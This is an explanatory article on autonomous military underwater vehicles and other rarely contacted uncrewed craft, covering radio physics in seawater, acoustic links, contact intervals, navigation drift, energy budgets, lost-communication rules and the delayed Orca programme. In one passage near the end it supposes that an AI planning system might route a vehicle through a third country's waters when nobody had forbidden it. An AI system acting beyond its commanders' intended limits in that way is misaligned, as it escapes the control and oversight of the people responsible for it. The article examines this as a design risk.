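# Autonomous military submarines and other AI-commanded vehicles that are rarely in contact: command, control and stability

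## What these vehicles are and why they are out of contact

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is a craft that operates underwater with nobody aboard. Navies have used them for decades, mostly to look for mines and monitor underwater movement, and several are now testing larger ones that could carry torpedoes or mines. Some can stay out for days or weeks, and commanders can't reach them for most of that time because seawater blocks almost all radio signals. This raises the questions of who can stop a weapon once it has left and whether two hostile states become more likely to fight when they own such weapons.

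In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a vehicle leaves port at nine on a Monday morning with orders to follow any foreign submarine that comes out of a certain bay. It is programmed to come up every 72 hours to receive messages. At three on Tuesday afternoon, the two governments agree to keep their vessels away from the bay. The order to turn back goes out within minutes but doesn't reach the vehicle, which is 60 metres down. The vehicle continues to carry out its original orders until it comes up on Thursday morning.

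Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* describes an autonomous submarine that could work under water for days, then surface to send its data and receive new instructions. The article reports on a 2015 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

A vehicle's contact interval, T, is the time between two occasions on which it can receive orders. If the situation is equally likely to change at any moment, a new order waits T/2 on average and T at worst, and one missed contact raises the worst case to 2T. For the invented vehicle, the waits are 36, 72 and 144 hours. These craft are slow, and *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, puts their usual cruising speed at 5 to 10 knots. In the 42 hours between Tuesday's agreement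 and Thursday's contact, the vehicle can still cover 210 to 420 nautical miles while following an order that its own government has withdrawn.

### Remote control, supervision, autonomy

UUVs differ in how much they rely on a person. A remotely operated vehicle has a human pilot, who steers it through a cable or with sound signals. An early one, which the University of Washington built with US Navy funding from the 1950s, took its commands by sound, dived to 3,000 metres and ran for four hours. A supervised vehicle finds its own way while a person follows its progress and can step in. An autonomous vehicle navigates, manoeuvres and adjusts to what its sensors pick up without outside help. The ability to carry out a whole mission this way, without new data or instructions, is usually called mission autonomy. Underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, are among the least autonomous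 of these vehicles. They follow a preset plan and can adapt it only a little, but they stay at sea for weeks to months, according to the survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024).

Furgolle notes that many vehicles called "autonomous" are not fully so, that most still run on programs with fixed responses to what they meet, and that in practice autonomy under water mostly means remote operation or supervision. Talk of submarines commanded by an AI therefore overstates what current hardware can do. This matters less for the problem of old orders, because the water makes a vehicle that follows a fixed list of waypoints as hard to call back as a more capable one.

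*A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a route planned before departure often becomes outdated or impossible partway through, because currents shift and unmapped obstacles appear. Its solution is a second layer of planning software on board, which keeps correcting the path using sonar and motion sensors. This works because the sensors can detect changes in the water around the vehicle, but they cannot detect that two governments have reached an agreement.

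Naval officers tend to sort the same range of vehicles by the human's place in "the loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers who modelled how a future attack submarine might run a group of UUVs, used three settings. With a human in the loop, one crew controls or watches one vehicle continuously. With a human on the loop, the vehicles act with some freedom and prompt an operator when they need direction, and in the model each operator handles up to 3 of them. With a human out of the loop, the vehicles need no input but can still take commands, and one operator can look after 18. Both figures are assumptions, and Landreth and Pfau call the first an approximation. In the model, eight vehicles and four crews scan 240 miles of sea a day under continuous control and 659 miles when the operators only supervise. Bad communications are therefore not the only argument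 for loosening human control, since each extra operator also uses up scarce bunks and food on the submarine.

Landreth and Pfau also assume that firing a weapon will still require a human in the loop. But they accept that navies will not have the continuous worldwide control over UUVs that air forces have over their drones, and that operators will control UUVs from fairly close by, with only occasional status messages at longer range. Together, these assumptions mean that an armed UUV must stay near its mother ship to remain under continuous control. A UUV that goes farther must either carry no weapons or operate under a different rule for firing them.

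The other common way to sort these vehicles is by size, which determines how far from home they can go. Furgolle gives four size classes, derived from a 2004 US Navy plan.

| Class | Typical weight | Launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | up to 50 kg | from a ship or boat | REMUS 100 |
| Light | about 250 kg | from a ship | REMUS 600 |
| Heavy | about 1,500 kg | from a ship or pier | Bluefin-21 |
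| Large and extra-large | 10 tonnes or more | from a pier or a specialised ship | Orca |

The boundaries between these classes are not firm. Bajon and Grand-Clément write in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*, a UNIDIR primer, that there is no universal classification, and Furgolle himself counts a three-tonne Australian vehicle among the extra-large ones (XLUUVs, in the naval abbreviation). The US Navy sorts vehicles into four groups, from small to extra-large, by the kind of opening or launching gear they need. The vehicles at the bottom of the table matter most for the question of contact, because they have room for batteries and weapons and can leave from a pier with no mother ship nearby to communicate with them.

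### Why seawater stops radio

Salt water conducts electricity, because the sodium and chloride ions in it are free to move. When a radio wave enters, its electric field pushes the ions back and forth. The currents turn the wave's energy into heat, and they also set up a field of their own that opposes the incoming one. The wave shrinks exponentially with depth. Physicists describe the rate with the skin depth, which *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017), a textbook, defines as the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 1/e of its starting value, or about 37 percent. For a good conductor such as seawater it is

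δ = √(1/(π f μ₀ σ))

where f is the frequency in hertz, μ₀ is the magnetic constant (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and σ is the conductivity in siemens per metre. For average seawater the customary value of σ is 4, the figure in *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021).

The two frequencies that matter for submarines are around 20 kilohertz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band, where naval shore stations transmit, and 76 hertz, which engineers call extremely low frequency (ELF). At 20 kilohertz the skin depth is 1/√(π × 20,000 × 4π × 10⁻⁷ × 4), or about 1.8 metres. At 76 hertz it is 29 metres. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so doubling the depth a signal can reach requires cutting the frequency to a quarter.

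Each skin depth costs 20 log₁₀(e), or 8.7 decibels. That sounds mild until one adds it up.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss at 10 m down | Loss at 100 m down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kHz | 1.8 m | 49 dB | 488 dB |
| 76 Hz | 29 m | 3 dB | 30 dB |

A loss of 49 decibels leaves about one part in 75,000 of the signal's power, which a good receiver can still detect if the shore transmitter is strong enough. No transmitter that anyone could build would overcome a loss of 488 decibels. At 76 hertz, a vessel 100 metres down still receives a thousandth of the power that entered the water. These figures fit the working depths in the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site, Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001), which are tens of feet for VLF and hundreds of feet for ELF.

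Ordinary radio penetrates seawater far less. *Surface Wave-Based Underwater Radio Communication* (2018) gives a skin depth of about 3.8 centimetres at 50 megahertz, and satellites use higher frequencies, which penetrate even less. The paper is one of several attempts to get round this limit by sending waves along a boundary, here between water and air, where they fade more slowly. Its antenna is meant for links of several metres. Simulations in the 2021 paper on surface waves predict a range of about 500 metres along a sandy seabed at 10 kilohertz. These ranges might be useful to a diver but are far too short to reach a vehicle hundreds of miles from its base.

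### What it takes to use very long waves

A 76-hertz signal gets through, but one reason not to use it for everything is that it carries information slowly. A signal can carry information only as fast as it can change, and a wave at 76 cycles a second cannot change very fast. The most a channel can carry is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A band as wide as a tenth of the carrier frequency would be 2,000 hertz at VLF and under 8 hertz at ELF. The signal that arrives at ELF is also weak, so log₂(1 + S/N) is small too.

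In December 1972 engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory rode the submarine USS *Tinosa* across the Atlantic to test whether extremely low-frequency radio could reach a submerged submarine. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* records that the submerged boat received a twenty-character message, sent from Wisconsin at 0.03 bits per second. At that rate one bit takes 33 seconds, so if each character took five bits, the message lasted about 55 minutes.

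A transmitting antenna works well when its length is a fair fraction of the wavelength, and at 76 hertz the wavelength is about 3,900 kilometres. The Clam Lake station had more than 28 miles of overhead line, roughly one percent of the wavelength. The Navy chose the site for its bedrock, which conducts so poorly that the current ran hundreds of metres down into the earth before returning, which made the antenna effectively larger. Even so, Clam Lake and a second station in Michigan together radiated only eight watts. An early design that could have survived a nuclear attack called for more than 100 buried transmitter bunkers and over 3,000 square miles of antenna. The Navy built only the two stations and closed them in 2004.

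No submarine could carry such a transmitter, so a boat could receive signals over the link but not reply. Messages were limited to about a few characters and served mostly as alerts. Naval Electronic Systems Command's *Extremely Low Frequency (ELF) Communications Program in Wisconsin and Michigan* (1981) describes short codes that would be used to order a submarine to carry on, change its operations, or come up and receive a fuller message by other means.

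In principle, ELF suits recall (cancelling an order after the vehicle carrying it out has left) rather well, because a "stop" signal is about the shortest message there is. But the receiving equipment is hard to fit on a UUV. The *Tinosa* trailed a long wire, and Furgolle judges that antennas for these frequencies are too long for small vehicles. A 20-metre XLUUV may be able to tow one, though this would only help a navy that still has a station to transmit.

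### Sound

Most underwater communication uses sound, which carries much further under water than radio. Light is the other option, but it fades within tens of metres, or about 100 metres in clear water.

Sound travels through the sea at about 1.5 kilometres per second, against 300,000 for radio in air. A message to a vehicle 100 kilometres away takes 67 seconds to arrive, and a question and its answer take more than two minutes, which is too slow for remote steering. Data rates are also low. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives 1 to 10 kilobits per second for acoustic links over tens of kilometres. The *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* survey gives about 10 kilobits per second out to 100 kilometres and at most 1 beyond that, and elsewhere gives only tens to hundreds of bits per second for the low frequencies that reach furthest. Layers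 of different temperature and salinity also bend the sound, and echoes from the surface and the bottom arrive late and blur the signal.

At 1 kilobit per second, a one-megabyte sonar picture takes over two hours to send, so an officer ashore will usually be unable to look at a target before allowing an attack. An order of 100 characters takes less than a second, so the obstacle to recalling a vehicle is distance, not the data rate. A vehicle moving away at 5 knots covers about 9 kilometres an hour, and if its acoustic link reaches 50 kilometres, it will be out of range in under six hours.

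Relays can extend the range. Furgolle describes seabed microphones connected to the coast by optical fibre, which China appears to have in some areas, and chains of UUVs that pass messages to a ship. He thinks such networks are hard to build even in a navy's home waters. Contact therefore depends partly on geography. A vehicle patrolling its own country's coast may be within reach most of the time, but there will be no friendly seabed microphones off an adversary's coast, where an outdated order could do the most harm.

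Acoustic transmissions also reveal the sender, because anyone with a hydrophone can pick them up. Researchers have developed ways to prevent this. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) reviews the main methods, which are to spread the signal's energy over a wide band until it looks like background noise, or to keep the power so low that an eavesdropper cannot separate signal from noise. Lower power also means less range or fewer bits for the intended receiver. Landreth and Pfau write that acoustic communication at longer range is possible, but they first set aside the risk that an enemy will detect or intercept it, which is the main concern in wartime.

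A vehicle that only receives messages makes no noise and stays hidden, but replying exposes it. A navy may therefore be able to send a recall order at little risk to the vehicle, yet have no way of learning whether the vehicle received it. The commander then has to tell a minister, or an adversary on the telephone, that the order to turn back has been sent, without being able to confirm that it arrived.

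### Coming up to receive

The remaining way to receive a message is to raise an antenna to where radio waves can reach it. Naval Electronic Systems Command describes the drawbacks of each method for a crewed submarine. A mast gives access to satellite links with high data rates, but it has to clear the surface, which makes the submarine easier to find. A floating wire or a towed buoy can pick up VLF without breaking the surface as a mast does, but the boat must still come up to shallow depth. The trailing gear also limits the boat's speed and turns, and both boat and antenna become easier to detect. VLF does have a long range, and American relay aircraft with trailing antennas could use it to reach submarines well over 3,000 nautical miles away.

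Furgolle judges that none of these devices particularly suits a small vehicle. A large UUV can manage them, but it has no captain. In the 1981 report, the submarine approaches the surface "at an opportune time", which someone on a crewed boat chooses from what the sonar shows. A UUV either follows a preset schedule or leaves the choice to software.

Owners will be tempted to leave long intervals between contacts because each trip to the surface risks discovery. As an illustration, assume that each trip carries a one percent chance of discovery, a made-up figure, and that the chances are independent. A vehicle that makes contact every 72 hours on a 30-day patrol surfaces 10 times and has a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of staying hidden. With contact every 12 hours, it surfaces 60 times and the chance drops to 55 percent. The real figures are secret and will vary with place and enemy, but surfacing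 more often for fresh orders makes discovery more likely.

### Silence that nobody can help, and silence that somebody chose

A vehicle may be out of contact because it is too deep to receive any radio signal and too far from any friendly source of sound. It may also be able to make contact but avoid doing so, as when it could raise a mast at any time but is programmed not to. The U.S. Navy wrote that its crewed submarines must remain silent and undetectable to do their job, and the same reasoning applies to any UUV whose value depends on staying hidden.

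Relays, better modems and cheaper seabed networks will shrink the set of places where contact is impossible. They will do much less about chosen silence, though people often expect better technology to fix both. A navy with a perfect two-way link would still tell its vehicles not to answer off a hostile coast. The distinction also affects responsibility. A navy that sets the contact interval at 72 hours when 12 was feasible has decided how old its orders may become, and it cannot later attribute the delay to physical limits.

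Surface vessels and aircraft don't have to communicate through water. Uncrewed boats use radio and satellites, and on long missions the satellite link can be continuous. Solar-powered boats can stay out for months. But Bajon and Grand-Clément name jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (feeding a receiver false signals) and hacking as ways to disrupt the link between a remotely piloted vehicle and its operator, and they consider surface systems especially exposed. A large armed drone aircraft normally occupies one pilot for its whole flight. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot can't steer the aircraft, and it follows its program. The owner may also impose radio silence, since a transmitter in the air or on the surface gives away its position. In both cases the craft is out of contact and acting on its last orders, as a submarine is underwater.

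Aircraft and surface boats still differ from submarines. An aircraft runs short of fuel within hours or days, which limits how old its orders can get. A surface boat can try the link again at any moment, without first having to climb 60 metres. But a submarine's owner plans its contact interval, while an enemy chooses when to start jamming and will probably choose a crisis, when orders change fastest.

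### Four terms from nuclear strategy

Arguments about how these vehicles affect the risk of war use a few terms, most of them from the study of nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state whose airfields and harbours have been destroyed still has it if one of its ballistic-missile submarines is at sea and undetected. These submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Two rivals that each keep such submarines safely at sea come close to it, because whichever attacked first would still suffer retaliation.

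Escalation is an increase in the violence or stakes of a conflict, and it need not be deliberate. In accidental escalation, a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend, through malfunction, error or incomplete control of its forces. For example, a UUV whose navigation has failed might lay its mines in the approaches to a neutral port. In inadvertent escalation, a state intends the act but does not know that it crosses an adversary's red line. For example, an admiral might send a UUV to trail what he thinks is an ordinary attack submarine, in waters where the other side hides its nuclear missiles, and the other side might conclude that he is preparing to destroy those missiles.

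The vehicle that left port on Monday does not quite fit these terms. Nothing in it broke, and its government intended the order when it gave it. By Wednesday the government wanted the opposite but could not make that happen. This is incomplete control, so any clash that followed would count as accidental. The other government would see a foreign vehicle trailing its submarine out of a bay that both sides had promised to leave alone, and would have little reason to think it an accident.

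## How a vehicle carries out a mission between contacts

Between contacts, a vehicle acts on the instructions its operators loaded and on what its sensors detect. The public evidence on how well this works consists mostly of trial plans, audits and programme documents. It is lopsided because navies are more willing to publish what they want from a vehicle than how it performed.

In 2019 the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), an arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence that pays outside firms for research, offered £2.5 million to a firm that could turn an existing crewed submersible into an autonomous one. DASA's *Competition document* (2019) includes a sample surveillance mission, with sensors and no weapons. The vehicle leaves its dock, travels under water to an area where ships pass, and watches and listens for up to three months at or below periscope depth. When a ship of interest goes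 by, the vehicle reports it and keeps watching. It then returns to harbour on its own. DASA wanted a vehicle that could do this up to 3,000 nautical miles from its starting point. The document contains requirements, not results, but the mission is a useful example because it uses every part of the machine.

### The plan

The operators start with a route, which is a list of waypoints with a depth and a time for each. They add boundaries the vehicle must stay inside, a timetable of contacts, a description of what is worth reporting, and a response to each likely fault, from a leak to a missed message. In *Use of Large Unmanned Vehicles in Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2022), a paper for the Naval War College, the US Navy officer Flakus argues that operators must plan with special rigour, because they are unlikely to get a chance to change the task later.

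The plan also depends on maps. Furgolle expects autonomous vehicles to need charts of the seabed, currents and temperature layers before they leave. Specialised ships collect this information over long periods, and governments treat it as sensitive and do not always share it. A navy therefore tends to have better charts of its own waters than of a rival's.

Instructions can also conflict. Suppose the vehicle is running just inside a boundary when its forward sonar detects a fishing net, and the only clear way around is across the boundary. The vehicle will enter forbidden water if avoiding collisions ranks first, and will stop or hit the net if the boundary does. A captain could consider how much trouble a small trespass would cause that week, but the software needs a ranking set before departure.

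The vehicle also needs time to react. If its sonar detects the net 200 metres ahead, it has about 130 seconds at 3 knots and 49 seconds at 8 knots. For its first round of trials, DASA asked only for simple, forward-looking obstacle avoidance outside shallow water.

### Keeping track of position

Satellite navigation relies on radio, so a submerged vehicle works out its position by dead reckoning, adding the movement it has measured to its last known position. *XLUUV*, Boeing's page on the Orca, which it builds for the US Navy, lists the usual equipment. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation. A Doppler velocity log bounces sound off the seabed and calculates speed from the echo's change in pitch. Depth sensors measure vertical position, and a program called a Kalman filter combines the readings.

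Every measurement is slightly wrong, and dead reckoning adds up the errors. Boeing gives no figure for the resulting drift, so the estimates here use an assumed 50 metres an hour. If the drift is always in the same direction, because the compass has a small fixed error, the vehicle is 3.6 kilometres off after 72 hours. If each hour's error is random and independent of the last, the errors partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of time, to 50 × √72, or about 420 metres. Real equipment has both kinds of error, and over a long mission the fixed kind causes most of the drift.

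Navigation error can grow much faster in deep water. When the seabed is out of range, the Doppler log can measure speed only relative to the surrounding water, which may itself be moving. A half-knot current that is missing from the vehicle's charts carries it 12 nautical miles off course each day.

To correct the drift, the vehicle needs a fix from outside. It can come up for a satellite signal, use sound beacons that somebody has placed on the seabed, or match the shape of the bottom against a stored map. The Kalman filter then weighs the fix against the dead reckoning according to how uncertain each one is. If the typical error is 400 metres for the dead reckoning and 100 metres for the map match, the filter moves its estimate a fraction

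K = 400² / (400² + 100²) = 0.94

of the way towards the map match, and the typical error falls to about 97 metres. This works only if the software has a fair idea of its own uncertainty. If it rates its dead reckoning as good to 10 metres when the true error is 400, K drops to 0.01 and the filter all but ignores a good fix.

A vehicle should get its satellite fix and its messages on the same trip up, since coming up for either carries much the same risk. The time between contacts then limits both the age of its orders and its position error. With the assumed fixed drift, a vehicle that comes up every 12 hours has a position error of at most 600 metres, apart from the error in the fix itself. At 72 hours the limit is 3.6 kilometres, and an unknown current could make the error many times larger. A vehicle could then enter another state's territorial waters while its own log placed it outside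 them. The government operating the vehicle would deny the intrusion in good faith, because the log would show none.

Furgolle lists many recent navigation improvements, including smaller inertial units and better terrain matching. He still considers navigation a crucial problem for any vehicle that has to do more than follow a programmed path.

### The energy budget

A vehicle uses energy to move and to run its computers and sensors. The power needed to push a hull through water rises roughly with the cube of speed, so total power is H + kv³, where v is speed, H is the steady demand of the equipment and k depends on the hull. Dividing by speed gives the energy for each mile:

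E = H/v + kv²

At very low speeds, a vehicle wastes energy because its equipment has to run for longer to cover the same distance, while at high speeds it wastes energy on drag. If the propeller uses power kv³ at speed v and everything else aboard uses a constant power H, the vehicle uses the least energy per unit of distance when v³ = H/(2k). The propeller then uses half as much power as everything else aboard.

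Boeing's figures for Echo Voyager, the prototype for its Orca, are consistent with this. Flakus gives a top speed of 8 knots, a best speed of 2.5 to 3 knots, and a range of 6,500 nautical miles. In the simple model, a vehicle with a best speed of 3 knots uses 2.6 times as much energy per mile at 8 knots as at 3. At 3 knots, 6,500 nautical miles takes 90 days, which happens to match DASA's three months.

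The vehicle spends much of that time travelling. Flakus measures about 2,450 nautical miles from Guam to Avacha Bay, on Russia's Pacific coast. The round trip takes 68 days at 3 knots and leaves enough energy for about 22 days of cruising before the vehicle heads back. It could stay longer by mooring itself to the seabed, an ability Boeing advertises for Orca, although its sensors would still draw power.

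Orca has batteries and diesel generators. The diesels need air, so the vehicle has to come up to recharge. DASA accepted that its own test vehicle might be noisy for short periods while recharging. Listening for messages adds little risk when Orca is already near the surface, so its owners could give it new orders at each recharge. Furgolle notes that most underwater vehicles rely on batteries alone, which limits their endurance, and that lithium-ion batteries are still not quite reliable enough for military use.

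### Recognising a ship

On station, the vehicle has to pick out the ships its operators care about. Engines and propellers give each ship a characteristic sound, which software can compare with stored recordings. Flakus thinks Orca will almost certainly be worse at this than a crewed submarine, since it is too small for a large sonar array and has no experienced sonar operators aboard. Analysts of underwater sound train for years and sometimes decades, and they may need weeks or months to work through the recordings from one mission. Furgolle, who is a little more hopeful, writes that onboard processors can already classify and locate targets by sonar and send the result as a short text message, although object recognition is less advanced under water than on land and in the air.

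Even good software will produce mostly false reports if the target is rare. Suppose 1,000 ships pass in three months and two of them are targets. Software that recognises 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other ships will produce, on average, 1.8 correct reports and 20 false ones, so only about one report in twelve is right. Each report requires a transmission that might give the vehicle away. The operators can make the software stricter, but then it is more likely to miss the two targets.

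They also have to decide in advance what a detection should trigger. Flakus suggests that a vehicle could break off and report at once if a submarine threatens the commander's own forces, leave behind a buoy that transmits after a delay if conflict is near, or log the detection and carry on in peacetime. But the operators choose the setting before departure, and relations can change afterwards. A vehicle that left in peacetime might spend the first weeks of a crisis logging a submarine that its operators urgently needed to find, without reporting it.

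### When a contact fails

If all goes well, the vehicle comes up on schedule, receives any new orders and goes back down. It is unclear whether some designs can do this. In 2022 Flakus could not tell from public information whether Orca would have a mast or buoy for two-way messages. DASA left remote re-tasking and remote aborts to its second round of trials.

Sooner or later a contact will fail, perhaps because the antenna has broken, the shore station is off the air, or an enemy is jamming the signal. The vehicle's software often can't tell which, because in each case the only evidence is that no message arrived. A lost-communications rule sets what the vehicle does next. Navies publish little about the settings they use, so the drawbacks below are inferred from the energy, navigation and exposure limits already described. No published trial has measured them.

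The operators first have to choose how many missed contacts should trigger the rule. A 90-day mission with a contact every 72 hours has 30 contacts. If each has a 5 percent chance of failing for some harmless reason, a rule that responds to a single failure has a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of being triggered needlessly during the mission. Requiring two failures in a row lowers that chance to about 7 percent, but the vehicle then responds six days after the last good contact instead of three.

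Then they choose the response.

| Response | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission | The orders keep getting older, with no limit until contact resumes or the mission ends |
| Wait in place | The chance to resume, and a position the owner can estimate | Energy, and a longer stay in what may be a sensitive area |
| Surface | The best chance of restoring contact or recovering the vehicle | Its concealment, and possibly the vehicle itself |
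| Return | The vehicle | The mission, and days or weeks of travel without contact |
| Shut down | Near certainty that it will take no further action | Probably the vehicle, which may also become a hazard to shipping |

Returning is often the cautious choice for an unarmed vehicle, but the trip from Avacha Bay to Guam takes 13 to 40 days, depending on speed, and the vehicle may be unreachable for all of it. Because the trip is 2,450 miles and the vehicle's total range is 6,500, it must also turn back with at least 38 percent of its energy left, and more if the current is against it. If the vehicle returns after two missed contacts in a row, an opponent can easily end the mission by jamming both.

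Shutting down leaves a valuable vehicle drifting or lying on the seabed, where somebody else may find it. Furgolle expects navies to fit devices that help them recover a lost vehicle or make it self-destruct, which would add to its price.

Operators could set a different response to missed contacts for each leg of a mission, since continuing may be harmless in the open ocean but unwise near a foreign coast. It helps if the commander ashore knows these settings. For example, a commander who knows that the vehicle turns for home after two missed contacts can estimate where it is without hearing from it, and can tell another government roughly when it will have left the area.

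None of these rules would have helped on the Tuesday when two governments agreed to clear the bay. A lost-communications rule takes effect only when a message is due and does not arrive, and the vehicle's next contact was not due until Thursday.

To deal with orders cancelled between contacts, operators have to make the vehicle treat silence as an instruction not to proceed. Another of DASA's sample missions does this. A vehicle carrying a sensor package stops just outside the area where it is to place the package, rises to periscope depth and waits for a "go code". If no code comes, it stays out. Once the vehicle has gone in, its orders could also lapse after, say, 24 hours unless a message renews them. It could then act on a withdrawn order for at most 24 hours, however badly the radio link failed. But it would have to come up at least once a day, and anyone who could block the signal could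 stop the mission. Navies that prize concealment will not like that trade-off, though current technology allows it.

### Fixed responses and planning by an AI system

All the behaviour described so far can run on instructions that people wrote in advance, specifying an action for each condition. Even when a vehicle carries route-planning software, a person has chosen the destination and what the vehicle should do there. An AI system that planned the mission would receive a goal, such as finding out which ships use a strait, and would decide where to go, how long to stay and when to report.

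Suppose the usual channel into the strait is blocked. A vehicle with fixed instructions tries the alternative route in its plan and, if that is blocked too, waits or goes home. Its commander can read every possible response before it leaves. A vehicle with a planning system might find another way in, which could be exactly what the commander wanted, but it might also run through a third country's waters if nobody had forbidden it. Its commander can read the goal and the prohibitions beforehand, but has to run tests to find out how else it might respond. This would matter less with a vehicle in constant contact, because a person could veto a strange plan.

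Furgolle wrote in January 2026 that autonomous underwater vehicles remain "largely pre-programmed", even when they adapt a route or avoid an obstacle. He calls the technology for fully autonomous military operations embryonic and writes that the transition from automation to autonomy has scarcely begun. He describes full autonomy as the ability to carry out complex missions as well as a human crew could.

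He sees two ways this outlook could improve. More powerful onboard computers already allow better tactical decisions in machines with one narrow job, such as the newest torpedoes. He expects wider autonomy to depend on agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps, and on how well it can combine and interpret information in an opaque environment. His judgement about software will therefore probably become outdated sooner than his judgements about batteries, sonar and seawater. Even a better planner would still have to work from a position estimate that drifts and sonar contacts that are uncertain.

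Makers describe their vehicles in grander terms. Boeing advertises "infinite reach and endurance" for Orca, but lists a range of up to 6,500 nautical miles on the same page. It also says Orca can carry out complex missions in clear and congested waters "without physical human contact". This need not contradict Furgolle, because a vehicle can go for months without anyone touching it and still follow a fixed program the whole way. Boeing gives no trial results on the page, so a reader can't tell how congested the waters were or how often somebody sent new instructions.

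### The large vehicles

The table below compares vehicles big enough for long missions. The entry for Orca draws on Boeing and US audits, and those for the Australian and British vehicles draw on Furgolle. The entries for the Chinese vehicles draw on *Uncrewed and Undersea* (Sullivan, 2026), a policy paper that relies largely on open sources.

| Vehicle | Size | Stated or reported role | State of testing |
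|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (United States) | 15.5 m long | Laying mines at first; later also surveillance and seabed work | Navy received a first test vehicle in December 2023 and planned further tests for 2025 |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | 3 tonnes | Detecting and countering submarines | Navy had received the first by November 2025 |
| Excalibur (United Kingdom) | 19 tonnes | Experiments for the fleet | Sea acceptance trials began in 2025 |
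| HSU-100 (China) | about 15 m long | Reconnaissance and seabed mapping | On parade in September 2025 |
| AJX002 (China) | 18–20 m long | Laying mines | On parade in September 2025 |
| Two unnamed craft (China) | 40–42 m long | Unclear | In trials off Hainan as of October 2025 |

The last column mixes different kinds of evidence. A delivery shows that a navy has accepted a hull, and acceptance trials show that it met some agreed standard. Sullivan counts eight large vehicles in the Chinese parade as operational and concludes that China has more of them than all other navies combined. The parade is good evidence that the hulls exist, but it does little to show that any of them can hold a position off a distant coast or return home after a month. Sullivan is more careful about the two 40-metre craft, which he describes as not yet operational. China may well be ahead, and its industrial effort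 is plainly large, but the public record doesn't show how its vehicles behave when they are out of contact.

### What delayed Orca

Orca has the most detailed public record because the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported on it. In January 2015 the Navy identified an urgent need for a new way to lay mines, and in the 2017 fiscal year it chose Orca to meet that need. Boeing was to deliver the first of five vehicles in December 2020. GAO's *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (2022) found the programme at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original estimate of $379 million. About $73 million of the increase paid for an extra test vehicle.

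The causes GAO described in 2022 were mostly physical. The original battery supplier dropped out, and a new one had to design a battery that met the Navy's safety rules. By June 2022 the Navy still had no battery to test. The watertight containers for the electronics needed a different material, which took longer to obtain and was harder to work with. Boeing redesigned parts of the vehicle because the Navy wanted to lift it by crane. The pandemic disrupted supplies. Boeing also submitted more than 1,500 requests to depart from the agreed specification. Thirteen were major, and the Navy had approved two of those by May 2022.

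GAO also criticised the Navy's management. Although the Navy meant to use the five vehicles on real missions, it classed them as prototypes and so did not require Boeing to show that it was ready to build them. The Navy also had no detailed cost estimate and had not analysed whether the schedule was realistic.

This account of the delays does not mention autonomy software, but none of the five vehicles was finished, so the omission is not evidence that the software worked. Shepherd's *GAO* (2025), an article for the trade outlet Inside Defense, reports that in January 2024 the Navy named autonomy, battery endurance and navigation among Orca's critical technologies. Marine Technology News' *Supersize It* (2025) reports that GAO found that difficulties with autonomy, navigation and endurance had contributed to the delays and costs. These trade articles are weaker sources than the audits themselves,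 and neither explains what went wrong with the autonomy.

By June 2025 the Navy had spent about $885 million on Orca over eight years, according to Breaking Defense, and GAO doubted that it would ever become a programme of record, with an established place in the budget. Defense Daily's *GAO Shows More Orca XLUUV Delays* reports that a later GAO assessment put the total delay at about five years. By then the Navy had turned to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, for another very large underwater vehicle.

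Delays like these are weaker evidence about autonomy than they seem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time to deliver a major American weapon at over 12 years, and most of those weapons have crews. Orca's record shows that building a large uncrewed submarine on schedule is hard, but the audits examined money and dates and were not meant to assess whether the submarine would behave sensibly between contacts.

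### A ship with nobody aboard

The US Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel is a planned uncrewed ship that would add missile launchers to the fleet. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that the Navy fixed the requirements for this programme and for Orca early on, an approach that tends to slow development and make the result less useful when it arrives. In 2025 the Navy planned to merge the programme with the one for medium-sized uncrewed ships, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Says Navy To Merge MUSV and LUSV Programs*.

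Operating at sea is easier for the surface ship. It can take satellite fixes continuously, so its position error need not grow. Its diesels have a constant supply of air. It can use radar and cameras as well as sonar to identify other ships, and can send a picture to a person ashore for a second opinion.

Jamming removes most of those advantages. The ship then falls back on its own lost-communications rule, though the options have slightly different drawbacks than they do for a submarine. Surfacing doesn't apply, waiting in place leaves the ship in full view, and continuing is riskier in busy water, where other ships expect it to give way. It also has the same problem with machinery, because a clogged fuel filter that an engineer could easily fix may end the voyage of a ship without one.

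### What trials leave open

DASA's trial plan gives a good idea of what navies test first. By the end of the first stage, a vehicle had to dive to a set depth, follow waypoints, avoid simple obstacles, release a payload and run for 24 hours. Its intended mission lasts about 90 days. The second stage allowed up to two years for harder tests, including long periods under water and remote re-tasking, but DASA said these could be done separately. A vehicle could therefore pass every test without ever having recovered from a navigation error while low on power and out of contact.

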